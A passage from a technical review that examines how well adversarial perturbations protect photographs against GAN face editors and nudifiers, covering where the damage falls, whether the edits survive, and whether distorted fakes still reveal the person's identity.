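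The Jacobian, the J in the earlier gradient formula, is a table of these responses. Its entry Jᵢⱼ is the change in output pixel i divided by the tiny change in input pixel j that caused it. A small perturbation η changes the output by approximately Jη. Diagonal entries, where i equals j, describe how an input pixel affects the same position in the output, and the other entries describe its effect elsewhere.

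For a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, a translator's Jacobian has nearly 39 billion entries, so Yeh and colleagues sampled it. They changed one pixel of a portrait slightly, ran the black-to-blond translator and compared the result with the normal output. The output changed near the altered pixel and hardly anywhere else, so they concluded that the Jacobian is close to diagonal. The test used one randomly chosen portrait and one translator, and the paper shows the changes as pictures without measuring how far they spread.

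The paper offers some indirect support for this conclusion. Yeh and colleagues assumed J was nearly diagonal to estimate the gradient for a nullifying attack, and their estimate matched the true gradient at least three times as closely as one from an imitation of the translator. However, this method only requires J to resemble its own transpose, and J could do so even if it had large entries far from the diagonal.

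Suppose that the Jacobian is exactly diagonal. Each output pixel then moves by its own sensitivity, or gain, times the change in the matching input pixel. The budget ε applies to each pixel separately, so the strongest attack changes every pixel by the full ε, and the damage is greatest wherever the gain is highest. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, for a picture of just two pixels and a budget of 0.05:

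| Pixel | Gain | Change in the photograph | Change in the output | Squared error | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 6% |
| Background | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 94% |

The background accounts for 94% of the squared error and 80% of the absolute error. If the forger crops out the background, the remaining body has changed by only 0.05. This is no more than the perturbation changed the original photograph, an amount the protector chose because people would hardly notice it.

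Designing the attack to count only distortion of the body wouldn't help in this example, because the body pixel has already moved as far as the budget allows. It would only leave the background cleaner. To distort the body more, the protector would need a larger budget or a more sensitive translator.

Counting only the body's error does help when the same input pixels affect both regions. Take two neighbouring pixels at the edge of the body, which change by a and b, and suppose that the body in the output changes by a − b while the background changes by 2(a + b). Raising both pixels by 0.05 changes the background by 0.20 and the body not at all, for a total squared error of 0.04. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.05 changes the body by 0.10 and the background not at all, for a total of 0.01. The ordinary attack maximises the total, so it raises both pixels and leaves the body untouched,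 whereas an attack that counted only the body's error would raise one and lower the other.

Something like this conflict seems to occur in practice. In *ID-Guard*, Qu, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to produce perturbations that damage faces. When they removed the parts of its loss that concentrate the damage on facial features, the average squared error on the face fell from 0.425 to 0.189. Some of that drop may have occurred because a single network had to produce perturbations against five translators at once.

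The Jacobian is also reliable only for small changes to the input. A change as large as Yeh and colleagues' default budget can alter the sensitivities that the Jacobian measures.

### Where would a nudifier be most sensitive?

There are reasons to expect a higher gain on the body than in the background, the opposite of what the two-pixel example assumes. A translator that copied the background faithfully would have a gain of about 1 there, so the perturbation would appear in the output at its original, barely visible strength. On the body, the same translator has to generate skin and shading from cues in the photograph, and a perturbation can imitate those cues.

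Choi and colleagues found that a network's sensitivity to perturbations depends on the information its task requires. They restricted some perturbations to coarse patterns and others to fine ones. Coarse patterns did more damage to a network that sharpens blurred photographs, which they attribute to its reliance on information in the blurred areas. Fine patterns did more damage to networks that use traces of texture to enlarge small pictures. By the same logic, a nudifier should be most sensitive to changes in the clothes and the body.

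But a CycleGAN redraws every pixel, including the background, and it may not copy the background at a gain of 1. Choi and colleagues did not measure damage by region either, so their results don't show where a nudifier's output would be distorted.

If perturbations distort the output only locally, the protector has to perturb the body to damage it. Work on face-swapping is consistent with this. *Phantom* (2026) compares perturbations spread over the whole picture with others confined to the face, the areas around it or single features such as the eyes. Those confined to the face gave the best balance between protection and visible artefacts. However, this comparison concerns where the perturbation is applied, which doesn't establish where the damage appears.

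The effect of cropping also depends on whether the translator's response is purely local. *Anti-Forgery* (2022) warns that a forger could crop the protected photograph before translating it and so discard the perturbation in the background. If the response is purely local, cropping would remove only the damage to the background, because the perturbation on the person would still be there. If the translator also uses the background when it redraws the body, cropping would weaken the protection on the body too.

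### Translators that repaint only part of the picture

Attention masks like GANimation's limit where a translator makes changes. *GANimation* (2018), the paper that introduced that editor, gives the rule for mixing the new colours, C, with the original photograph. If A is the share of new colour at a pixel, between 0 and 1, then

output = A·C + (1 − A)·x

The design is meant to leave hair, hats, glasses and jewellery unchanged while the face moves. It also limits what a distorting attack can do. The output is the protected photograph wherever A is 0, so the error there cannot exceed ε. At Ruiz and colleagues' usual ε of 0.05, the squared error in those areas is at most 0.0025, a twentieth of their threshold for counting a picture as disrupted.

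Damage therefore tends to fall in the edited region, where no crop can remove it without also removing the edit. But the untouched area lowers the average error. If a new expression repaints a tenth of the picture and the mask stays fixed, the average squared error in that tenth would have to reach about 0.48 before the whole picture counted as disrupted. With pixel values from −1 to 1, that is a typical error of 88 brightness levels out of 255. A badly distorted mouth could fall short of that, so GANimation's low disruption rates may understate the damage to the edited region. *CMUA-Watermark* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this dilution by measuring error only where the edit has substantially changed the photograph.

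The mask doesn't stay fixed, however, because the generator computes it from the protected photograph. If the perturbation changes the new colours by ΔC and the mask by ΔA, the change in the output is approximately

A·ΔC + ΔA·(C − x) + (1 − A)·η

The middle term allows damage outside the intended region. If the attack opens the mask over the background, the generator's new colours appear there. They may look wrong, because the closed mask normally hides them and errors in them therefore had little effect on training. Attention masks make damage to the background less likely but don't rule it out.

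Attention masks can also make an attack fail. The translator repaints different parts of the face for different expressions, so a perturbation computed for a smile may distort an area that the translator leaves unchanged when it closes the eyes. Ruiz and colleagues noticed that attention-driven editors such as GANimation were a problem when the protector had guessed the wrong edit. They described the mask when discussing this problem but did not test whether it was the cause.

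AGGAN, another face editor with a built-in attention mask, gives mixed evidence. Huang and colleagues added one universal perturbation to thousands of celebrity photographs and ran the outputs through a liveness detector, software that checks whether the face in front of a camera is real. Before protection, the detector accepted 66% of the fakes from both StarGAN and AGGAN with high confidence. After protection, it accepted 21% of StarGAN's and 56% of AGGAN's. The mask may explain AGGAN's resistance, but the two networks also differ in other ways. Qu and colleagues used perturbations designed to damage the face and got an average face error of 0.376 on AGGAN and 0.362 on StarGAN. An attention mask evidently does little to protect the face from distortion when the attack targets the face and the edit repaints it.

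### What researchers have measured

Qu and colleagues provide the clearest example of misplaced damage. They show a forged portrait next to a disrupted version that the usual whole-picture test counts as a success, even though the damage is mainly in the background and the face is largely intact. They chose this example to argue for measuring the face separately, and they don't report how often such cases occur.

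The example is unsurprising. If a person fills a third of the picture and comes out perfectly, the other two-thirds need an average squared error of only 0.075, on the scale from −1 to 1, to bring the whole picture up to the threshold. That is a typical error of about 35 levels out of 255.

Qu and colleagues also attacked translators that they had deliberately made resistant by training them on protected photographs. They conclude that these attacks mainly distorted the background and left the face unaffected. The results for RelGAN, another face editor, support this. Under PGD, its face error fell from 0.615 to 0.018, well below the threshold. For StarGAN, the error fell from 1.102 to 0.141, which is still almost three times the threshold and means a typical error of 48 levels. The attack therefore did affect StarGAN's faces, although a face-recognition network still rated them as similar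 to the faces in the undamaged fakes. Qu and colleagues give no matching figure for the background, so their claim that most of the damage fell there relies on example pictures.

The pattern may also come from how they trained these translators. The training perturbations came from their own network, which concentrates damage on the face, so the translators probably learned to resist that damage in particular and remained more vulnerable elsewhere. The result is a warning about forgers who retrain their translators, but it is weak evidence of where an attack damages an ordinary translator.

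A measure of distortion in the face alone is poorly suited to fake nudes, because it leaves out the body along with the hair, neck, clothes and wallpaper. With a nudifier, a low face error could mean that the attack had ruined only the wallpaper, or that it had made the body unrecognisable as a body and prevented most of the exposure. Qu and colleagues' measure would also miss damage to the hair, although three of their five StarGAN edits change hair colour.

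A rough comparison between papers suggests that strong attacks on ordinary translators damage the person as well as the surroundings. Using PGD against StarGAN, Qu and colleagues measured an error of 1.102 on the faces in the outputs, while Ruiz and colleagues measured 1.479 over whole pictures. The face error is about three-quarters of the whole-picture error, so the face is somewhat less damaged than its surroundings but still badly damaged. The ratio is only approximate because the photographs, and possibly the attack settings, differed. Damage that misses the person is probably a bigger problem with weaker attacks or more resistant translators, when there is too little damage to cover the whole picture.

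No study of GAN translators appears to measure the damage separately for the edited region and the background. Doing so would not be difficult, because Huang and colleagues already mark the pixels that an edit changes, and averaging the error over the remaining pixels would give the figure for the background. Running this experiment on the translator that recolours shirts would test the cropping claim on full-body photographs without making a nude picture of anyone.

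## Does the unwanted edit survive the distortion?

The edit may stay visible even when the damage falls on the edited region. Hardly anyone has checked whether this happens with GAN translators. The closest thing to a direct test is a few pictures in an appendix to the 2021 paper by Yeh and colleagues. The rest of the evidence comes from measures designed for other purposes.

### The blond-hair test

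Yeh and colleagues tested the distorting attack from their 2020 paper on a translator that turns black hair blond. The test favoured the protector, who had full access to the translator's weights and knew which edit it would make. The outputs had scattered patches of colour, but the hair was still blond. They conclude that the attack "could not protect the images from the intended manipulation".

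In 2020, Yeh and colleagues had attacked the same kind of translator in the same way and reported great results. Their goal then was a broken picture that anyone could identify as fake, and a portrait covered in coloured patches meets that goal. The attack was no weaker in 2021, but by then they wanted the hair to stay black.

Some blond hair survives an attack that pushes the output as far as possible from a blond portrait, evidently because the attack couldn't change those pixels enough within its budget. With complete control over every hair pixel, it would leave no blond at all, because dark blue is much further from pale yellow than another shade of yellow is. The stray blond patches probably have a different cause. The translator has learned to paint blond hair, and painting it over a dark jacket moves those pixels a long way from the normal fake, which is what the attack is optimized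 to do. If nudifiers respond similarly, a distorting attack could make one paint skin in the wrong places without removing it from the body, though nobody has tested this.

Results on other translators suggest that whether the edit survives depends on the task. The distorted outputs for street scenes and building facades were still label maps, but with the wrong labels. Yeh and colleagues remark that a self-driving car might see obstacles where there was only road. In the night-to-day pictures, blobs covered parts of the image, which is closer to what someone would want from a damaged fake nude. Yeh and colleagues call the three sets of results "drastically different". A protector who can't run the forger's translator can't know which kind of damage to expect.

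This evidence is thin because it consists of a few chosen pictures, with no count of how many portraits kept their blond hair and no judgement from anyone outside the research group. The paper argues for nullifying attacks, so the researchers had a reason to show distorting attacks at their worst.

Hair colour is also an imperfect stand-in for nudity, and testing on it could make distortion look either less or more effective against nudity than it is. A few blond patches are enough to make hair look partly blond, whereas scattered patches of skin colour may not look like a body. But people recognise a naked body largely by its outline and shading, so wrong colours would hide nudity less well than they hide blondness. The pictures do show that a heavily distorted output can still contain a visible edit, even when the protector has full access to the translator.

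### What a whole-picture error counts

A count of surviving edits would be better evidence than example pictures, but the standard success rates don't measure that. The 0.05 rule of Ruiz and colleagues can count an attack as a success when the edit survives, or as a failure when it doesn't. Two invented cases, both with pixel values from −1 to 1, show how.

- A translator gives someone blond hair, which covers 20% of the picture. The attack leaves the hair exactly as the forger wanted and causes a squared error of 0.0625 everywhere else, a typical error of 32 brightness levels out of 255. The average is 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.05, so the rule counts the photograph as protected.
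- A translator adds glasses, which cover 4% of the picture. The attack turns them into meaningless noise with a squared error of 1.0 and changes nothing else. The average is 0.04 × 1.0 = 0.04, so the rule counts this as a failure.

The rule can even reject an attack that removes the edit completely. In a separate experiment, Ruiz and colleagues found that GANimation's edits changed a photograph by an average squared difference of 0.0215. If an attack cancelled a typical edit and the translator returned the original photograph, the output would differ from the intended fake by only that amount, which is less than half of what the rule requires.

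Comparing pixels with the normal fake has another weakness for nudity, because there are many ways to draw a naked body. Qiwei and colleagues show pairs of diffusion outputs that differ greatly in pose, texture or where the nudity appears, but are both clearly sexualised. Their own measure also works pixel by pixel, but it measures exposed skin, which is what makes the image harmful.

The distortion score that Yeh and colleagues proposed is no better at detecting an edit, and its dependence on the units makes matters worse. A change of units multiplies both distances by the same factor, which would cancel in an ordinary ratio but doesn't cancel in this score's ratio of logarithms. Here is the same attack in three sets of units, for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels whose output changes three times as much as its input:

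| How the squared distance is measured | Input | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, pixel values from 0 to 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.16 |
| Total, pixel values from 0 to 255 | 65 million | 195 million | 0.06 |
| Average per value, from 0 to 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0153 | 0 |

The last row scores 0 because logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative. In those units, more damage to the output would make the ratio smaller.

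Even when scores are in the same units, they don't show whether the edit is gone. On the black-to-blond translator, distorted outputs averaged 0.16 and outputs from a nullifying attack averaged 0.13, although the nullifying attack aims to restore the black hair. The clearest case is the attack Yeh and colleagues made through their newly trained discriminator. It kept the unwanted frown out of their example portrait, yet its average distortion score on that translator was 0.

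### Measuring only the edited pixels

Huang and colleagues saw the problem with small edits and devised a measure to fix it. They show a portrait to which HiSD has added glasses. The attack visibly spoils the area around the eyes and the glasses don't come out properly, but the whole-picture rule counts the result as a failure. Their measure therefore ignores every pixel that the edit leaves more or less alone:

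Mask = 1 where ‖G(x) − x‖ > 0.5, and 0 everywhere else

masked distance = Σ Mask · ‖G(x) − G(x + η)‖ / Σ Mask

The first line compares the normal fake with the original photograph and marks the pixels that the edit changed substantially. The second averages the attack's effect over only those pixels to give the masked distance. A photograph counts as protected if this distance is above 0.05. In the two invented cases, the distance is 0 for the untouched blond hair and 1.0 for the ruined glasses, so the measure classifies both correctly.

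The attack they tested this way, CMUA-Watermark, is a single perturbation that anyone could add to any portrait, with a budget of about 0.05. Building it takes 128 training portraits and four translators:

1. Take a batch of portraits and compute PGD perturbations against the first translator, starting from the current watermark.
2. Average the gradient directions over the batch, so that the result reflects what faces have in common.
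3. Blend the averaged perturbation into the watermark.
4. Repeat with the next translator, and then with the next batch.

Because PGD ignores the size of each gradient, a translator's influence on the watermark depends on its step size, so an automatic search picks a separate one for each translator. Without the averaging and the search, a universal PGD perturbation protected 84.5% of portraits against StarGAN but only 1.5% against AttGAN and 0.1% against HiSD. Averaging alone raised protection against AttGAN to 82.5% but cut it to 27% against StarGAN, and only averaging and search together worked on all four translators.

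These are the results on almost 20,000 celebrity portraits. The last two columns give the share of fakes that a liveness detector accepted as real faces with high confidence.

| Translator | Masked distance | Protected | FID | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 0.20 | 100% | 201 | 66.3% | 20.6% |
| AGGAN | 0.13 | 99.9% | 51 | 65.9% | 55.5% |
| AttGAN | 0.05 | 87.1% | 65 | 55.1% | 28.1% |
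| HiSD | 0.11 | 99.9% | 93 | 63.3% | 3.9% |

The protection rates are impressive for one fixed pattern, and they held up on two other collections of faces, where AttGAN's rate was slightly higher. Unlike whole-picture rates, they show that the damage reaches the edited region. But the masked measure is still a distance from the intended fake, and a picture can be far from that fake while showing the same edit in another form. If the translator was meant to add black glasses and the attack turns them bright red, the masked distance is very large, but the person is still wearing glasses. A fake nude with the wrong skin tone would also count as protected.

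The threshold for success is also low compared with the size of the edit. A pixel enters the mask only if the edit changed it by more than 0.5, but the attack succeeds if it changes those pixels by just over 0.05 on average. An output that barely passes is therefore about 0.05 from the fake and still at least 0.45 from the original photograph, or nine times as far.

AttGAN's average is right at that level. By the same reasoning, even StarGAN's outputs, at 0.20, were on average at least 0.30 from the original in the edited region, and so closer to the fake. This assumes that Huang and colleagues used the formula as printed. They call their measure L², so they may have squared the differences. A value of 0.05 would then mean a typical distance of 0.22, and only AttGAN's outputs would necessarily be closer to the fake.

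When pixel values are close, most of the edit could remain in place even if the reported result is "87% protected". A viewer still might not see the edit, because even a small change can break up a fine detail such as the rim of a pair of glasses.

The mask also leaves out pixels whose colour barely changes, which would matter especially for nudifiers. If a nudifier replaced a skin-coloured top with bare skin, much of the body might not count as edited. If no pixel changes by more than 0.5, the mask is empty and the formula divides zero by zero.

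### Quality scores and liveness checks

Huang and colleagues didn't rely on distance alone. They also used the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, a standard way to judge generated images. A network trained to recognise objects turns every picture into a list of numbers that describe its content. FID then compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those lists for two collections of pictures:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

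The score is low when two collections are similar. Huang and colleagues take a high score to mean that the fakes are poor pictures, and by that interpretation the watermark seriously damaged StarGAN's output.

FID gives one score for a whole collection, so it doesn't measure how many pictures kept the edit. The results also don't include a score for the undistorted fakes, which would show how much of AGGAN's score of 51 comes from the attack. FID tends to be higher for small collections, too. On 100 faces from films, AGGAN's score rose to 129, although its masked distance stayed at 0.13.

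The scores don't follow the masked success rates either. When Huang and colleagues ran the universal PGD attack on HiSD, it protected one portrait in a thousand but still had an FID of about 44. That is nearly as high as the 51 for AGGAN, where the finished watermark protected almost every portrait. Some of the comparison figures also look wrong. Three attacks have identical FID scores on all four translators, even though one protected 3% of portraits against StarGAN and another protected all of them.

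The liveness detector provides a narrower but more concrete test: whether software at the first stage of an identity check would accept the fake as a real face. The watermark's success on this test varied widely by model. After protection, HiSD's fakes almost never passed, but more than half of AGGAN's still did, even though the masked measure had counted 99.9% of the same AGGAN portraits as protected. AttGAN had the lowest protection rate of the four, yet the detector's acceptance rate for its fakes roughly halved.

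Huang and colleagues also tested the face checks on two social apps, Tantan and Jimu, which require users to upload a real face. Some StarGAN fakes passed, but the examples made from protected photographs did not. The researchers don't report how many attempts they made.

These results matter to someone who fears impersonation, but they are weak evidence of whether an edit survived. A liveness detector doesn't check for glasses or blond hair, so it can reject a face with the edit intact or accept one from which the edit has disappeared. It doesn't assess the body either, so a failed liveness check wouldn't help someone shown in a fake nude.

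### What detectors and viewers make of distorted fakes

A direct measurement would use a classifier trained to detect the edit, such as blond hair in a portrait. Training one would be simple, since the CelebA photographs in most of these experiments come with labels for 40 attributes. No published test seems to have run such a classifier on distorted GAN outputs, and the nudity detector that Qiwei and colleagues used has so far been applied only to diffusion outputs. A classifier trained on clean portraits might make mistakes on smeared ones, so the test would also need people to judge the hair colour. In the closest precedent, 50 people helped Yeh and colleagues set the pass mark for nullifying attacks, but there was no such panel for distorting attacks.

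In *DeepFake Disrupter*, however, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested whether distorted outputs still pass as real by running deepfake detectors on StarGAN fakes distorted by the attack from Ruiz and colleagues. They used 100 real portraits and 100 fakes for each edit and reported precision, which here means the share of pictures judged real that were real.

For blond hair, a detector built on the Xception network classified 99 of the 100 real portraits as real. Its precision was 0.51 without the attack and 0.55 with it, so it must have also classified about 95 of the ordinary fakes and about 81 of the distorted ones as real. For the other four edits, it classified between 78 and 88 of the distorted fakes as real. In the same paper, iterative attacks of this kind disrupted 100% of StarGAN's outputs by the 0.05 rule.

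Two other detectors did better, accepting between 55 and 60 of the distorted blond fakes. One of them is hard to assess because it recognised 60% of real portraits in one of the paper's experiments and 98% in another. The Xception result is more consistent and more worrying, because a platform that relied on such a detector would let through most of the distorted fakes, including many that a person would notice at once.

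Wang and colleagues responded by training a network to produce perturbations, scoring it partly on whether the detector classified the fake as fake and the protected photograph as real. With these perturbations, the Xception detector classified only about 2 of the 100 blond fakes as real. The outputs had a mean squared error of 0.33, compared with 1.32 for an ordinary iterative attack. The attack exposed far more fakes with a quarter of the pixel error because it targeted what the detector responds to. An attack that targeted a nudity classifier might make similar gains against nudity, although it could also fool the classifier while people still saw a naked body.

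People notice distortion more readily than these detectors do. In *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) showed videos to 40 non-experts and asked whether each looked suspicious or fake. The protection was a pattern of faint stripes in the blue channel of the face, computed without access to the forger's software. The researchers then made forgeries with two face-swapping programs and one that matches lip movements to new speech.

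| Videos | Judged suspicious or fake |
|---|---|
| Originals | 0.8% |
| Protected originals | 3.3% |
| Forgeries from unprotected videos | 56.7% |
| Forgeries from protected videos | 90.7% |

The forgeries from protected videos had yellow and purple discolouration on the face, and viewers caught them far more often. Detection software improved much less, by 8 to 11 percentage points. Hu and colleagues also tried CMUA-Watermark on the forgery programs, which it was not built to disrupt, and it raised the detection rates by only 0.3 to 3.1 points.

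This is the best available evidence that distortion can make people distrust a fake, but it comes from face-swapping and lip-syncing in video. The stripes are also not strictly a distorting attack, since nobody computed them against a translator. Participants judged only whether something was wrong with each video, not who was in it or what the person appeared to be doing. A purple tint on a face doesn't hide the person's identity or apparent actions.

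## Can the person still be recognised?

A distorting attack usually makes a face ugly. If viewers can still recognise the person, the defence adds to whatever harm the forger intended, because people can laugh at a smeared, discoloured face even when they know the picture is fake. Qu and colleagues raised this concern in *ID-Guard*, first posted in 2024, and call the result stigmatisation.

Some social apps recognise the people in uploaded pictures, tag them and use the tags in their recommendations. If such an app can still match a distorted face to the right person, it could recommend the picture to that person's friends with the name attached.

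### A stricter test

Qu and colleagues count a photograph as protected only if the distorted fake meets two conditions:

- The average squared error over the face is above 0.05. The rest of the picture doesn't count.
- The identity similarity between the normal fake and the distorted one is below 0.4.

The similarity comes from ArcFace, a face-recognition network that turns each face into a list of numbers. For two lists a and b,

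similarity = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value near 1 means that the network sees the same person, and a value near 0 means that it sees no resemblance.

Neither condition is enough alone. With pixel values from −1 to 1, darkening a whole face by 29 of the 255 brightness levels gives an error just above 0.05, but friends would still recognise the person. Qu and colleagues show a similar example, in which the attack blackened the face but left its features in place.

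A low similarity can be just as misleading, because a network may fail to recognise a face that people still know. Baek and colleagues tested NullSwap, which disrupts the part of face-swapping software that extracts identity. On StarGAN, its outputs had a mean squared error of only 0.0054, or about 9 brightness levels if pixel values run from −1 to 1. Yet the face recogniser measured a bigger change of identity than it did for the attack by Ruiz and colleagues, which had an error over 50 times as large. A person would almost certainly still see the same face in the NullSwap outputs.

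There is also a problem with comparing one fake with another. What matters to the person is whether the distorted fake looks like them, and translators change people's faces even without an attack. Baek and colleagues therefore propose a calibrated ratio:

ratio = 1 − d(x, G(x)) / d(x, G(x + η))

Here d is the identity distance from the original photograph x. The ratio is 0 if the perturbation does not increase the translated face's distance from x, and 0.5 if it doubles that distance.

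The correction can reverse the verdict on an attack. On a diffusion-based face editor, one attack changed the output more than any of its six rivals, according to a measure designed to match human perception. It also scored well on identity when Baek and colleagues compared fake with fake, but mainly because of background artefacts. Its calibrated ratio was 0.012, meaning the face was only about 1% further from the real person than in an ordinary fake. Qu and colleagues' test also compares fake with fake, so it may overstate how well some attacks hide a person.

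### How earlier attacks do

Using a budget of 0.05, Qu and colleagues ran several earlier attacks on CelebAMask-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The two most useful to compare are the attack by Ruiz and colleagues, which targeted only StarGAN, and CMUA-Watermark, which uses a single pattern for any portrait and several translators.

| Translator | StarGAN attack: face error | Similarity | Passed | CMUA-Watermark: face error | Similarity | Passed |
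|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 1.047 | 0.023 | 100% | 0.586 | 0.368 | 58.4% |
| AGGAN | 0.114 | 0.479 | 29.2% | 0.062 | 0.646 | 1.6% |
| FPGAN | 0.134 | 0.369 | 47.2% | 0.052 | 0.486 | 12.6% |
| RelGAN | 0.021 | 0.753 | 0.1% | 0.296 | 0.630 | 7.0% |
| HiSD | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.1% | 0.055 | 0.603 | 16.5% |

CMUA-Watermark had protected nearly 100% of portraits against StarGAN, AGGAN and HiSD on the masked measure Huang and colleagues devised for it. Part of the gap between those results and the new figures arises because the masked measure doesn't include identity. But the new figures come from a competing team, which used different portraits, some different translators and more kinds of edit on HiSD. The percentages also depend on the photographs. On another collection, CMUA-Watermark passed against AGGAN 29.4% of the time instead of 1.6%.

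The StarGAN attack is strong evidence that distortion does not generally leave people recognisable. Its loss has no term for faces or identity, yet every StarGAN output passed the strict test on this collection and two others. When the protector has the right translator, heavy distortion can hide a face even if the attack was not designed to.

StarGAN is easy to disrupt, though. When Qu and colleagues added random noise to photographs instead of an adversarial attack, StarGAN's average output still met both conditions, with a face error of 0.070 and a similarity of 0.261. The same noise barely affected RelGAN's output, where the similarity stayed at 0.905.

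The low pass rates in the table have two causes. The StarGAN attack failed to transfer to HiSD, another translator. The face error was 0.004 and the fake came out almost undamaged, so this result doesn't show whether distortion hides faces. CMUA-Watermark on RelGAN produced an average face error about six times the threshold, but the similarity was 0.630 and only 7% of outputs passed. Unless a few ruined portraits account for most of that average, the attack damaged many faces without hiding whose they were.

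Even when the protector has full access to the translator, an attack can exceed the error threshold and leave the person recognisable. A single-step attack on RelGAN gave a face error of 0.140, nearly three times the threshold of 0.05, but a similarity of 0.766. PGD on the same translator raised the error to 0.615 and cut the similarity to 0.145. On RelGAN at least, the person stays recognisable after moderate distortion but not after heavy distortion, and the threshold is too low to distinguish the two.

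### Evidence from other teams

In *A Knowledge-guided Adversarial Defense for Resisting Malicious Visual Manipulation*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary attacks mostly change colour and texture, leaving the outline of the face clear. They tested this partly with MTCNN, a program that finds faces, using attacks with full access to each translator. Under the attack by Ruiz and colleagues, MTCNN failed to find a face in 97.6% of StarGAN's outputs and 78.8% of HiSD's, but only 24% of AGGAN's.

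The AGGAN result supports their argument, because transfer can't explain it. The StarGAN result supports it much less.

Their own attack also moves the landmarks that define the shape of the face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and replaces squared error with a measure of structural difference that is closer to human vision. Under this attack, the face detector MTCNN missed all of StarGAN's faces, 91.6% of HiSD's and 89.6% of AGGAN's.

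People may still recognise a face that a detector misses. *TAFIM* (Aneja, 2021) pushes the translator's output towards a single colour. When Zhou and colleagues ran this attack on StarGAN, MTCNN missed 98% of the faces, but the outlines in the pictures changed less than under any other attack they tried, so a friend might easily recognise the tinted faces. Zhou and colleagues asked people to rank the pictures by how distorted they looked, and their own attack came first, but they didn't ask whether anyone could tell who was shown.

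Venom, an attack from *Initiative Defense against Facial Manipulation* (2021), is the clearest example of a misleading success rate. When Li and colleagues tested it on StarGAN, 98.8% of the outputs passed the usual whole-picture test, yet the identity similarity was 0.720. Their own attack, AEGIS, had a slightly lower pass rate of 95.5% but cut the similarity to 0.111. On AttentionGAN, Venom again did better on the whole-picture test, with all of its outputs passing compared with 68% for AEGIS, but AEGIS cut the similarity to 0.137, compared with 0.553 for Venom.

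These figures may be unreliable. Qu and colleagues also tested Venom on StarGAN and got a similarity of 0.302, less than half Li and colleagues' figure. Li and colleagues report 100% success for a third method on AttentionGAN at an average distance of 0.000, which is impossible if success requires a distance above 0.05.

The AEGIS paper attributes the recognisable faces to the fixed limit on how much each pixel can change, which its method drops. That may be true of some translators, but the StarGAN attack in the table kept within such a limit and left almost no trace of the person.

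### Aiming at the face

ID-Guard trains a network that takes a photograph and produces a perturbation in a single pass. Its loss has three parts that concern the face:

- Face masks restrict the measured damage to the face, so the network gains nothing by ruining the wallpaper.
- An identity loss favours outputs that a face-recognition network no longer matches to the normal fake.
- A feature loss favours changes to the translator's internal representation of the face. Different translators extract features in similar ways, so this damage should carry over between them better than damage to the final pixels.

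The network also has to work against five translators at once, and with equal weights it would concentrate on the easy ones. One version of ID-Guard sets each translator's weight by the formula

weight = prior × −(1 − K) log K

where K is the current damage to that translator's output, capped at 1, and the prior is a power of ten that reflects how hard the translator is to attack. With natural logarithms, a translator at K = 0.5 has its prior multiplied by 0.35, and one at K = 0.1 has it multiplied by 2.07. Training therefore shifts its effort towards translators that still produce clean faces. With equal weights, ID-Guard passed on 100% of StarGAN's outputs but only 42% of HiSD's. With adjusted weights, it passed on at least 99.8% for all five translators.

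Qu and colleagues retrained the network without some or all of the face-related terms to find out what those terms contributed. These comparisons are the cleanest evidence available on hiding identity, because they ran every version themselves, under their own settings.

| Parts of the loss in use | Face error | Identity similarity | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.172 | 0.509 | 35.8% |
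| Masks and identity loss | 0.396 | 0.050 | 97.3% |
| Masks and feature loss | 0.431 | 0.148 | 93.7% |
| Identity and feature losses | 0.189 | 0.039 | 86.6% |
| All three | 0.425 | 0.031 | 99.9% |

Without any of the terms, the average face error was already more than three times the threshold, but only about a third of the outputs passed. The network could already damage faces, but it needed those terms to consistently damage the features that make a person recognisable.

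The version without the identity loss matters most for judging the result, because training against a face recogniser and then testing with one risks the NullSwap problem, where software no longer recognises the person but people still do. This version used only masks and feature loss, and it still brought the similarity down to 0.148. Heavy damage to the face evidently hides identity even when the training doesn't target a face recogniser. The version without masks is less reassuring. Its similarity was very low, but more of its outputs failed, probably because the visible damage was too slight. Some of those fakes may have fooled ArcFace while still looking like the person.

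Targeting the face also helps when the protector uses one fixed pattern for every photograph. Qu and colleagues' universal pattern succeeded on 77% of RelGAN's outputs and 90.2% of HiSD's, compared with 7% and 16.5% for CMUA-Watermark.

### Face search and retrained translators

Qu and colleagues ran the distorted fakes through three commercial services: Google, the Chinese search company Baidu, and StarByFace, a website that matches faces to celebrities. ID-Guard misled Google and StarByFace more than 95% of the time and Baidu more than 75%. CMUA-Watermark and Venom hardly ever misled Baidu.

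This is useful protection against automatic tagging and strangers who look up a face. Baidu would still have a good chance of identifying someone, because a forger who makes several fakes of the same person needs only one that the service can match. Celebrities are a special case, since search engines hold many pictures of them. An ordinary person might be harder for software to find but just as easy for colleagues to recognise.

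The protection drops sharply when the forger's translator differs from the protector's copy. Qu and colleagues retrained StarGAN from scratch with the same design but a different random seed and data split. Against this retrained model, success rates fell from 100% to about 60% for ID-Guard and from 100% to 23.4% for the StarGAN attack by Ruiz and colleagues. Against a retrained RelGAN, ID-Guard still succeeded 72% or 91% of the time, depending on how it weighted the translators.

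A nudifier's operator may use a different design and entirely different photographs, so a change of random seed is about the smallest difference a protector could expect. Tests on GANimation, which was not used to train ID-Guard, are closer to that situation. ID-Guard damaged the face more than its rivals at every budget in those tests, but Qu and colleagues acknowledge a noticeable drop. They report this comparison as face error, which doesn't show whether anyone could still recognise the person.

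### Writing a warning into the fake

In *Defending Fake via Warning* (2023), Zhai, Ni and colleagues proposed making a warning pattern appear in the fake. The protector chooses what the damage looks like, so the person avoids the stigma of a monstrous face. A warning is also more informative than a random smear, which viewers might blame on a bad camera or a corrupted file. The faint stripes that Hu and colleagues add to videos also become conspicuous only in the forgery, but they don't spell out a warning.

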